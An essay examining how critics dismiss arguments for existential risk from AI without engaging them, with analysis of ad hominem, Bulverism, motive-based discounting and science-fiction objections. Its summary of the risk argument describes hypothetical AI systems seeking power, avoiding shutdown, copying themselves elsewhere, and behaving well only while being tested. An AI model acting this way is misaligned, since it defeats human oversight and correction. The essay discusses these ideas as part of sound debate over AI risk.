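# Why people dismiss AI risk without engaging its arguments

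## What counts as dismissing an argument without engaging it

AI risk here means existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide harms from AI, traces the worry from Samuel Butler's fiction in 1863 to the computer scientists Alan Turing in 1951 and Norbert Wiener in 1960. Wiener thought the danger lay in the difficulty of making "the purpose put into the machine" match what people want. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* developed the argument at length in 2014, and in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, left Google partly to speak freely about the dangers. Plenty of other researchers think the risk is negligible. Many of them explain why, but some reject the conclusion without saying which step in the argument fails.

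One example is a reply the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave in an April 2024 interview with *El País*, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Responding to the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity, she called it "very unlikely and speculative", said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and added that the idea takes attention from more important things. She identifies a step she rejects, the one about the machine's values, but she gives no reason for rejecting it and does not mention the standard answer that people who make the argument give to this objection. Her remark about attention, even if true, has no bearing on whether the risk is real.

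Three sentences in a newspaper don't give a scholar's whole position. Mitchell had argued the skeptical side in a debate against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark the year before. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a passage engages the argument than whether its author does.

### The argument a critic has to answer

The argument comes in several versions. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote one of the most explicit, with a probability for each premise. A simplified version, close to his, has five:

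1. People will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals over long periods, and those goals may differ from the ones people meant to give them.
3. Such systems would seek power and resist correction.
4. People may fail to prevent this, or to stop it once it starts.
5. The resulting loss of control would be permanent, and might kill everyone.

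The premise about goals rests partly on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding means to an end. If a programmer reverses the score that a strong chess program tries to maximize, the program will search just as skillfully for the surest way to lose. The thesis extends this to much more capable systems. It implies only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, not that the goals will be bad. The standard answer to Mitchell is therefore that a system could understand human values perfectly well and still not act on them. The rest of the premise depends on how hard it is to specify what one wants. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate this with the usual example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

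Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, supports the premise about power. Suppose one system's goal is to cure a disease and another's is to make paperclips. Neither can achieve anything more after somebody switches it off, and both get further with more money and computing power. If somebody rewrites a system's goal, it will work toward something else from then on, which is a loss by its current goal. So both systems have a reason to avoid shutdown, acquire resources and protect their goals, even without any hatred of people or instinct for survival. How strong that reason is in practice depends on how far ahead a system plans and how freely it chooses its methods, and there is a good deal of serious disagreement about this.

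*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds an easily overlooked condition to the premise about control: some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system that knew this could behave well for as long as people were testing it.

A critic's rebuttal may apply to only one version of the argument. The reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues includes an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves its own intelligence until it far surpasses humans. Carlsmith puts less weight on that idea, so refuting it may not refute his version. The podcast host Liron Shapira, who thinks extinction is likely, defended a shorter argument in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* in June 2026. He claimed that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people will not align the first such systems with human goals, and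 that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal equilibrium. The five premises above do not include the last of these claims.

A skeptic can also think the conclusion improbable without thinking any single premise false. The probability of reaching the conclusion by this argument is the product of the probabilities of its premises, each given the ones before it. If each of the five has an 80 percent chance, the result is about 33 percent, and if each has a 50 percent chance, it is about 3 percent. For such a skeptic, naming the faulty step means saying how the doubt is spread across the premises. Concerned readers will object that 3 percent is a high chance of extinction, which is a fair point about what to do but doesn't change the arithmetic. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who are themselves concerned about AI risk, call this point about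 many contingencies incorrect because AI is already harmful and grows more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. Their answer addresses harm in general rather than extinction, which was the subject of the objection.

### A test with four parts

Here, engaging an argument means stating it in a form its defenders accept, saying which premise or inference you reject and why, and answering the best-known reply to your objection. Dismissing an argument means rejecting its conclusion without doing this.

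The requirement to restate the argument is close to the principle of charity, the rule that one should read an opponent's words in their most reasonable sense before criticizing them. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this ability, the ideological Turing test, named after Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation. A partisan answers questions while posing as a member of the other side, alongside people who really belong to it, and passes if judges cannot pick him out. The judges are useful because, if the only standard were "a form its defenders accept", the defenders could reject any restatement by saying that the critic had misunderstood.

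Defenders of the argument are sometimes to blame when critics fail to engage it, because a claim is hard to restate when its defenders haven't settled on what it is. Swoboda and colleagues find that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably. Bengio does this when warning about the risk, and Aidan Gomez, who criticizes the focus on existential risk, does something similar when dismissing it.

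Charity and Caplan's test concern only how a critic restates the argument. Someone could imitate a concerned researcher flawlessly, then just say that it is all nonsense, and this would still be a dismissal. The requirement to answer the best-known reply matters more than it might seem. For example, the objection that people can simply cut the power to a dangerous AI names a premise (that people may fail to stop the system) and gives a reason to doubt it. But it is the first objection nearly everybody thinks of, and proponents of the argument replied long ago that a system that foresaw being shut off would copy itself elsewhere, or give nobody cause to shut it off until too late. A critic may think that reply weak, but one who doesn't address it has not reached the point where the two sides disagree. Only the best-known reply has to be answered, because a duty to answer every reply would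 never end.

### How to deny each premise

None of this favors the conclusion. A critic can deny any of the five premises and still pass the test. Shapira himself keeps a list of dozens of objections a critic could start from, called the Doom Train because each is a stop where a passenger may get off before the end. Many are slogans as written ("It's just math"), and to pass the test they would need a reason and an answer to the usual reply.

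In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. The title is mocking, but Newport identifies the premise he rejects, the initial one that AI companies can build superintelligence, and gives a reason. He argues that nobody knows how to make such a machine and that scaling up language models will not be enough. His response to the usual reply, that the models will program better versions of themselves, is weaker. He calls it a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s, but the age of an idea is no evidence against it. His complaint that it lets people skip the technical details is a better point. One of his readers answered with ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The best models scored under 2 percent on it early in 2026, and the reader wrote that they had completely solved it by September. Another reader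 objected that benchmarks check contained bits of knowledge and do not measure raw intelligence. If the first reader has the scores right, a jump of that size still makes it harder to maintain that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations" away. It does not establish that the present methods lead to superintelligence, so the premise remains in dispute.

In Shapira's *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (May 2026), the exercise scientist Mike Israetel objects to the premise about goals, arguing that a superintelligence could inspect a desire such as making paperclips and change it. The usual reply is that the system would judge the change by its existing desire and so see it as a loss. A critic can answer that reply, for instance by arguing that training produces loose and conflicting dispositions, so the system has no single fixed goal by which to judge the change.

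Someone who rejects instrumental convergence has to show that even a fairly loose pursuit of long-term goals would not lead to a grab for power. They might say that clever employees work for less clever bosses every day without taking over the company. The obvious reply is that employees cannot copy themselves and are not much more powerful than everyone else put together. Pointing out that real AI systems are not perfect maximizers of anything is not enough either, because Carlsmith aimed to build his version of the argument without assuming that they are.

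*This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* (October 2026) has a good example of someone engaging the premise about control. In it, Shapira debates Zack Korman, who runs a security startup, read Bostrom at Oxford and was worried about AI in 2016. Korman now expects security failures to give people many chances to learn and to stop a dangerous project in time. Shapira answers that he cannot see anyone at the AI companies with a big red button. Korman replies that somebody at another company would notice the trouble, and that the American president could then order a drone strike. This is engagement because Korman responds to Shapira's objection, even if his response seems glib. The experts in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (September 2026) cover less ground in more technical detail. Vishal Misra of Columbia University points out that the internet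 has no central switch, and John Thickstun of Cornell that AI agents would need scarce chips and human help to get them. These are reasons against one route to disaster, and someone worried about a different route could accept them all.

An economist might object to the last premise that a superintelligence would gain more by trading with humans than by destroying them, since by the law of comparative advantage even a much weaker partner has something to offer. The critic then has to answer the reply that the law shows only that both sides can gain if they trade, not that the stronger side will trade when it could take, or that the weaker side will earn enough to live on.

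Tone is a poor guide to whether someone has engaged with an argument. Newport writes of a "fairy tale", and Korman says he regularly ridicules a researcher at MIRI, an institute that warns of extinction from AI. But the researcher keeps arguing with Korman, who calls him his favorite "doomer".

### Behavior that resembles dismissal

People who go through the whole argument together and still disagree have not dismissed it. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, to look for common ground, and the hosts said they were not trying to force agreement.

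A person who has met only the conclusion, perhaps in a headline, and has no opinion about it hasn't dismissed the argument. If the same person calls the conclusion absurd, that is a shallow dismissal, and explaining the premises might change their mind. A busy person may also say, "I haven't looked into this and I doubt it", which at least lets the listener know that the doubt is weak evidence. (Whether it can be reasonable for a busy person to reject an argument unread is a separate question.) Closed-mindedness is a trait, an unwillingness to change one's mind whatever the evidence or arguments. It doesn't always lead to dismissal, since a closed-minded debater may answer every premise with care, and open-minded people sometimes dismiss arguments too.

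Refusing a public debate is the weakest evidence that someone has dismissed an argument without engaging it. Debates favor people who think quickly and perform well on stage, and a critic can decline one and reply in print, as the psychologist Steven Pinker has done.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish AI risk "denialism", which dismisses the idea that the dangers exist, from "skepticism", which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. This distinction depends more on what a person concludes than on how they reach the conclusion. Someone with a careful proof that the risk is zero could count as a denialist, while someone who said there is probably a little risk, and thought no further, might count as a skeptic. Their survey also sorts objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presupposes that the objections are mistaken.

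### A hard case: Marcus Hutchins

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who slowed the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak by registering its kill-switch domain, argued with Shapira on X in October and November 2026. Their exchange is difficult to classify. The account comes from Shapira, who describes his business as documenting how "AI doom denialists" argue.

According to Shapira, Hutchins saw the announcement of the Korman debate and posted a screenshot with a line in quotation marks saying, in effect, that nobody should bother with cybersecurity because a hypothetical AI can bypass every control. Hutchins called this a perfect summary of "how deeply unserious these people are". Shapira replied that he had never said it, and had instead claimed that people will not be able to keep a running superintelligence inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Hutchins answered that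 this is easy to claim, since superintelligence does not exist and "can be ascribed any capability you want". He compared the dispute to six-year-olds arguing over whose imaginary superhero would win. Shapira responded with reasons for thinking that some predictions about superintelligence are well founded, and invited him onto the show. Hutchins said he would "sooner watch paint dry" and blocked him. He later posted that the whole idea was stupid and he did not believe superintelligence was even physically possible.

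The misquotation fails the requirement to state the argument in a form its defenders accept. Shapira's complaint that Hutchins then changed the subject seems less fair. Hutchins never took back the false quotation, but his next post addressed the claim that Shapira had just put in its place. In that post he made a real objection to the inference from "superintelligent" to "uncontrollable". He argued that if one side may give the imaginary machine whatever power it needs to defeat each defense, no defense can ever count against it, and the inference becomes true by definition.

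This objection can be answered by specifying the machine's powers before arguing about them. Shapira did roughly that in the debate that started the quarrel, proposing a billion minds running at ten times human speed, and Korman said that humanity would still win. Hutchins left before anyone could ask him about a similar scenario. The later remark about physical possibility denies the first premise, and Shapira's account includes no reason for it.

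Hutchins doesn't seem to avoid argument in his other work. He debated AI with the security writer Daniel Miessler in June 2025. In a September 2026 essay, Hutchins (2026) uses figures to attack the marketing claim that only AI can defend against attacks at "machine speed". *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, agrees with his conclusions but objects that he trusts some numbers in a vendor's press release and rejects another from the same release. That objection presupposes that he engaged with evidence. He has also made a video arguing that "doomers" distort the priorities of cybersecurity, which might well be true even if all five premises were true.

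So his posts to Shapira contain an argument, but they still amount to a dismissal because of the false quotation and the unanswered reply. He could have turned down the invitation without either.

Hutchins may be right even though he dismissed the argument without engaging it. If superintelligence is physically impossible, his one rude line was correct, and Korman, who worked through the argument with its defender, granted a false premise when he assumed for the sake of argument that the machine could exist. If superintelligence is possible and the first serious failure leaves no time for a second try, Korman was wrong even though he did everything the test requires.

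## Attacking the motives and credentials of the people who make the argument

Hutchins called his opponents "deeply unserious", which is a judgment about the people rather than their arguments. Critics of the argument for AI risk often point to its defenders' jobs, funding or lack of qualifications, and the defenders do the same to them. Logic textbooks list such remarks as fallacies, but some are good evidence when the person being criticized asks listeners to take a claim on trust instead of offering an argument they can check.

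### Ad hominem, the genetic fallacy and Bulverism

An ad hominem is a criticism of someone's character, competence or interests, offered as a reason to reject their claim. An insult alone doesn't qualify. If a critic calls Bostrom a crank and then shows that one of his premises is false, the refutation still works.

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false because of where it came from. The origin does not have to be the person now defending the belief. For example, chemistry grew partly out of alchemy, but that is no reason to doubt the periodic table.

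C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" in 1941 and expanded on it in a 1944 essay, which the website Fish Eaters reproduces. Bulverism's imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, was five when he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that nobody needs to refute an opponent, since one can assume that he is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly.

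Someone who commits an ad hominem treats a flaw in the person as proof that the claim is false. A Bulverist assumes the claim is false and explains why the person believes it, which distracts everyone from the missing proof. Suppose someone worries that people will lose control of AI. A critic commits an ad hominem if he replies that she must be wrong because she has no computer science degree. He commits the genetic fallacy if he replies that the idea is false because it comes from old pulp magazines. He commits Bulverism if he explains that she believes it because it makes her work feel important, unless somebody has already shown that the belief is false.

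Lewis was thinking of the Freudians of his day, who traced beliefs to hidden complexes, and the Marxists, who traced them to class interest. He asked them whether such influences taint all beliefs or only some. If they taint all beliefs, they taint Freudianism and Marxism too, and if they taint only some, the only way to find out which is to examine the reasoning. He compared this to checking a man's claim that he has a large bank balance. Redoing the man's sum will settle the matter, while studying his psychology won't. If the sum is wrong, his wishes may explain the mistake.

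He also pointed out that anyone can attack an opponent's motives. Critics told him that comfortable parsons had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in the next world. He agreed, and added that modern people have every reason to hope that nobody will judge them after death. An engineer who builds AI has a similar motive for thinking it safe, and someone who raises money to campaign against it has a motive for thinking it dangerous. Both would have these motives whether or not AI is dangerous.

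Lewis allows psychological explanations of why someone is wrong, as long as the refutation comes first. Explaining why someone failed to answer an argument is different, because a reader can establish that failure from the person's text without deciding who is right.

### When a motive is evidence

The bank example works because anyone with the figures can redo the sum. If the man won't show anyone the figures, his listeners have only his word, so it matters a good deal whether he is trying to borrow money. Lewis's claim that one can "never come to any conclusion" from a person's state of mind is too strong for cases like this.

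Probability makes the point more exact. Let D mean that some danger is real and W mean that an expert warns of it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the danger after the warning is

P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) / (P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × P(not D))

The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much likelier the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a listener first thinks the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, then hears a warning from one of three experts.

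| Expert | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Gains by warning | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 1% | 82% |

If a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance of danger, and an expert who gains by warning would warn 80 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real, the warning should leave the listener's estimate at 10 percent. It should lower the estimate only if the expert were more likely to warn when there was no danger, which would be odd. So a motive can justify ignoring a warning, but it can't show that the danger is unreal. People who say "they profit from saying that" often seem to conclude that there is no danger.

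Now suppose the expert publishes an argument instead, and that half the arguments from disinterested authors are sound, but only a fifth of those from authors with something to sell. A reader works through one of each and finds no fault. If this reader approves 95 percent of sound arguments and 5 percent of unsound ones, the chance of being sound rises to 95 percent for the disinterested author's argument and 83 percent for the other. For a better reader, who approves only 1 percent of unsound arguments, the chances rise to 99 and 96 percent. The author's motive matters less as the checking gets better, but it still matters, because an author with an interest may leave out inconvenient evidence, and a reader can't always notice an omission by following the steps.

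The case for AI risk combines reasoning that readers can check with claims they have to take on trust. Anyone can work through the argument that a system with a long-term goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. But hardly anyone outside an AI company can check what its unreleased models can do, and employees who estimate the chance of extinction usually don't explain how they reached their number.

### How far such attacks persuade people

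*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) measured how attacks on scientists change people's attitudes to the scientists' claims. The researchers tested 439 students at five American colleges, then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from an online panel. Each participant read twelve scientific claims, each credited to a named "Dr.", mixed with filler items. The researchers had invented the claims or picked obscure ones so that nobody would hold firm views about them.

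Six of the claims stood alone. The other six each came with a sentence attacking the research, the researcher or both. In one example, a Dr. Martinez claims that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Depending on the version, participants then read that his study had no control group, that the powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, or that his degree came from a university with very low standards, among other things. They rated their attitude to the truth of the claim on a six-point scale. The researchers compared each rating with the average for the same claim standing alone. These are the average shifts, where a minus sign means that people found the claim less convincing:

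| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| Fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| Financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Degree from a weak university | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Reputation for sloppy work | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Criticism of the data did not do more damage than criticism of the scientist alone, although the researchers had predicted it would. A conflict of interest hurt a claim about as much as a serious flaw in the study or fraud, and the differences among those four attacks were not statistically significant. The two attacks on competence had no reliable effect.

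It was reasonable for the participants to treat a conflict of interest as evidence, since they read only a one-sentence report of a finding they could not check. It is more doubtful that a conflict of interest should count as much as a missing control group, because a study without a control group gives little support to a claim about cancer rates, however honest its author is. Barnes and colleagues say that their research does not address what ought to influence people. They also gave nobody an argument to work through, so the experiment does not show whether people still discount a claim for its author's motives after checking the reasoning themselves.

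### Etzioni's survey and the insult to Bostrom

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* arguing that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat. He complained that Bostrom's main source of data on when human-level AI would arrive was surveys of researchers, and he offered a survey of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked one question of 193 of its Fellows, researchers honored for their long record in the field. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than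 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

Etzioni also quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The comparison is an ad hominem because it gives no reason to doubt any premise in *Superintelligence*.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered Etzioni's survey himself, and they pointed out that it had no question about a threat. Etzioni had inferred safety from the predicted dates by calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years", was counted among the unworried. By that reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change too. Bostrom had said in his book that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

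Bostrom did ask about harm in his own survey. Dafoe and Russell report that he asked the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

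Etzioni was entitled to attack Bostrom's surveys, since a survey is testimony and a critic may ask how the researchers collected it. His figures are also a fair answer to anyone who claimed in 2016 that most experts thought superintelligence was close, but they don't show whether it would be dangerous. The figures that Dafoe and Russell cite don't show how many experts feared human extinction, because "on balance bad" also covers many lesser harms. Dafoe and Russell also impute a motive when they accuse Etzioni of attacking Bostrom "under the pretext of disputing his survey results". But they had already explained what they thought was wrong with his use of the survey, which is all Lewis asks for.

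Etzioni apologized for the Trump comparison, writing that he should not have quoted it and that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He defended the survey as unique data but did not answer the objection that it had asked only about timing.

### The charge that warnings are hype

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

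Many critics answered that these warnings were marketing. Richard Seymour made the charge from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He also calls the warnings a distraction from present harm, which is a separate objection. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI*, a Czech news report, mentions two commercial motives that critics suspect: standing out from competitors and bending new regulation in the companies' favor.

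The charge has more merit than its critics tend to admit. Coxon and Hubinger were mostly giving testimony. Coxon told the public what people who build AI believe, and Hubinger gave a number. If the public case for alarm is that the people making the technology are frightened of it, it's reasonable to ask who they are and what they stand to gain. A writer in Prospect was dismayed that so few journalists had asked, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about who gets treated as an expert in news coverage.

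The charge also doesn't require anyone to be lying. Coxon anticipated it and replied that the developers sincerely believe what they say, but the *Prospect* writer suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth. A simpler mechanism is that people who already think superintelligence is near and dangerous are more likely to apply to a company founded on that idea. Agreement among its staff therefore partly reflects who applied, and an outsider should give it less weight than the same agreement among people who joined for other reasons.

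Still, some of these warnings came at a personal loss. Coxon left his job and Hinton left Google, which puts them closer to the expert in the table who loses by warning. Hubinger stayed, but telling the public that your employer has no plan seems a poor way to promote its product. A critic could reply that even this advertises how powerful the product is. But if every possible statement by an insider counts as hype, the theory no longer predicts which statements insiders will make, so their statements can't be evidence for it.

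*Jacobin* observes that the warnings haven't hurt business. That would be equally true if the technology were both lucrative and dangerous, so it doesn't show whether the danger is real. The companies also did not invent the argument. Wiener was writing in 1960, and Bostrom published his book before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A reader who distrusts everyone at both companies can disregard their estimates and their unverifiable claims about new models, but would still need to address the reasoning about goals and power.

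The *Prospect* writer contends that the real counter-argument is about how the claims are framed, not the probabilities, and so doesn't address the probabilities. Elsewhere the same writer argues that AI's real successes come from systems that do one thing very well. That is a reason to doubt that anyone will build superintelligence, and readers can check it against what current systems do.

Seymour thinks that warnings like Coxon's help the AI companies, but critics on the right think they are meant to cripple them. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) noted that prominent AI-risk advocates had quickly shared Coxon's post, and that in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds campaigns for strict AI regulation. One commentator it quoted saw a well-funded operation to help Democrats regulate AI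 "into oblivion". Coxon told a television interviewer that he had not worked with any third party. *Townhall* adds that Moskovitz is an Anthropic investor, which is hard to reconcile fully with either view of the warnings.

Its article concedes that none of this necessarily disproves Coxon's claims. Its point that he had reportedly spent less than two months at Anthropic does bear on his testimony, because that is a short time to learn what his colleagues think. But Hubinger, who leads a team there, backed him up, and according to Computertrends, so did Samuel Marks, who leads another team.

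A writer at the political news site Talking Points Memo noticed left-leaning critics reflexively responding that the companies were just trying to scare people. The writer shared some of the suspicion but thought the response fit the critics' assumptions too easily. The same post makes a more useful attack on credentials, arguing that most of the insiders who quote probabilities of extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect the disaster to come. Training language models doesn't make anyone an expert on pandemics, so this is a good reason to discount a percentage given without an argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom the post quotes, drew a similar distinction within Coxon's testimony. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but he found the account of the thinking at the two companies, which Coxon had seen for himself, "disconcerting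 (and plausible)".

By October, Zvi Mowshowitz, who is worried about AI, was writing in his newsletter, thezvi, that ad hominem attacks had become the main strategy against the growing public concern. He said the chief target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. This is one partisan's impression, not a count. He too attributes a motive to his opponents, saying they want to polarize the public against AI safety.

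### The TESCREAL genealogy

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in the journal *First Monday* about what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these overlapping movements hope to transform humanity through technology, while others give great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements gave rise to the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that at least matches human ability in every area. They trace the bundle back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Julian Huxley, for instance, popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

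Anyone who uses this history to reject the five premises commits the genetic fallacy. Karl Pearson was a committed eugenicist, but statisticians still use his correlation coefficient. The label also covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to ban it, so it can't explain why someone holds one view rather than the other.

But Gebru and Torres are mainly asking why so many organizations treat building AGI as a goal that needs no defense, and history is the right kind of evidence for that question. Their genealogy also suggests a legitimate worry about testimony. If the people who give high estimates of the risk read the same forums and learned the idea from one another, they are not independent witnesses. In the earlier example, a warning from one disinterested expert raised the probability from 10 to 47 percent. A second, independent warning would raise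 it to about 88 percent, but if the second expert is only repeating the first, the probability stays at 47 percent.

The paper also makes an argument that doesn't depend on anybody's ancestry. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task against what it is supposed to do. Nobody can do this for a system meant to do everything, so nobody can show that AGI is safe. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead. This argument comes close to the premise that people may fail to control AGI, so someone who cites the paper as a reason to stop worrying about AGI has overlooked it.

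### The same treatment for skeptics

People who worry about AI also classify their opponents. Before co-writing the 2023 survey of objections, Roman Yampolskiy wrote a paper alone with the same title, *AI Risk Skepticism*. He lists insults that skeptics have used, including "fearmongers", "luddite" and "AI weenies", and then sorts the skeptics into groups: non-experts, experts in AI but not in AI safety, people who are skeptical by profession, people who have not read the literature, people who have met only weak versions of the argument, and people with a conflict of interest because their careers and stock options depend on AI. He compares the AI industry to tobacco and oil companies and quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

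The point about salaries is as fair as the hype charge, and for the same reason. An AI developer who assures the public that AI is safe without giving an argument has told them little. But the two charges are hard to use together, because Seymour thinks money leads insiders to exaggerate the danger, while Yampolskiy thinks it leads them to deny it. Before discounting what an insider says, one has to know which way money biases that person.

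His treatment of expertise is harder to defend. If AI researchers are the "wrong experts", the right ones are mostly people who entered AI safety because they already thought the risk was serious. He then defines skeptics as people who doubt this community's consensus. He answers the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried by saying that facts do not depend on a vote, and that 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it. That is true, but it also undermines his own appeal to consensus.

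He models his definition of "denial" on the one for climate change, where the consensus rests on a long record of measurements. He admits that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker, and says that "skepticism" is a reasonable name for doubts about them. But later in the paper he calls the legitimacy of the risk "undeniable" and writes that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. By that reasoning, which resembles what Lewis described, anyone who remains unconvinced is either ignorant or not very sharp, and no informed disagreement could count against the conclusion.

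Yampolskiy goes through several dozen objections and answers most of them, usually in a few lines. One objection is that people can always switch an AI off. He replies that computer viruses are a crude form of hostile AI and nobody can simply switch those off. He is less careful with a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. He lists web developers among the non-experts whose opinions get too much attention, and he declines to describe several of Cegłowski's arguments because their names "hint at their quality". One of these is the argument from emus. It may be weak, but readers can't tell that from its joking name. Cegłowski argues that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control, and his example is the Australian army, which tried and failed to cull emus with machine guns in 1932.

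In his acknowledgments he admits that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished. He also says that both sides have biases, and proposes that juries of scientists from outside the field judge the evidence for particular claims. These jurors would have less to gain from either verdict, but under his own classification they would be non-experts.

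## Rejecting the claim as science fiction, religion, distraction or too far away

Some critics object to the kind of claim being made about AI risk rather than to the people making it. They call the claim science fiction or religion, or say that the risk is too far off to matter or that talking about it distracts from harms happening now. Each of these remarks can be short for an argument, but critics usually leave out the premise that the argument most depends on.

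### Science fiction

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in September 2026 that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk". "It's mainly there because of science fiction," he said, and because the entertainment industry has bombarded people with the idea for years. Yet according to Mounk, Kaplan has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. Kaplan ranked the risk of extinction with the chance that aliens might land tomorrow and wipe everyone out, though he didn't call it impossible.

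Written out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. People believe in the risk mainly because of films and novels.
2. If people believe in a danger mainly because of fiction, it probably isn't real.
3. So the risk probably isn't real.

The first premise may well be true of the public, but it is hardly true of Wiener or Bostrom. The conclusion depends on the second premise, which is the genetic fallacy unless someone has shown that there is no better reason for the belief. Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School mentions a good counterexample in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. In the early 1960s Arthur C. Clarke published a story in which an automated global network becomes conscious and wipes out humanity. No network has done that, but Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, later credited the story as an inspiration.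 Knowing that the story was fiction would not have helped a reader in 1965 decide which parts of it to believe.

A skeptic can defend a weaker version of this objection. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily, and anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can picture a robot uprising. That is a good reason to discount a feeling of dread, including the dread of engineers who grew up on the same films. It isn't a reason to doubt the five premises, which a reader can check without picturing anything. Mounk also mentioned, and set aside, a suggestion that reverses Kaplan's point. These stories could be one cause of the danger, because AI systems learn from text that includes them and may imitate the AIs they depict.

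The comparison with aliens has a different problem. Kaplan doesn't worry about aliens because the probability "appears to be fairly low", but that doesn't settle whether the risk from AI is also low. Nobody is trying to bring aliens here, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build AI that can improve itself, as Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out. The newsletter also uses the phrase "science fiction", but for the percentages that employees attach to extinction, which it calls guesswork dressed up as mathematics. That seems a fair criticism of the numbers, but the newsletter adds that it would be unwise to discount the fears completely.

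Kaplan made a more serious objection in passing, which denies the premise about goals. He warned Mounk that he would protest whenever anyone spoke as if AI systems had "independent goals". The usual reply is that the premise doesn't require a machine to want things as people do. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it still picks moves that lead to a win.

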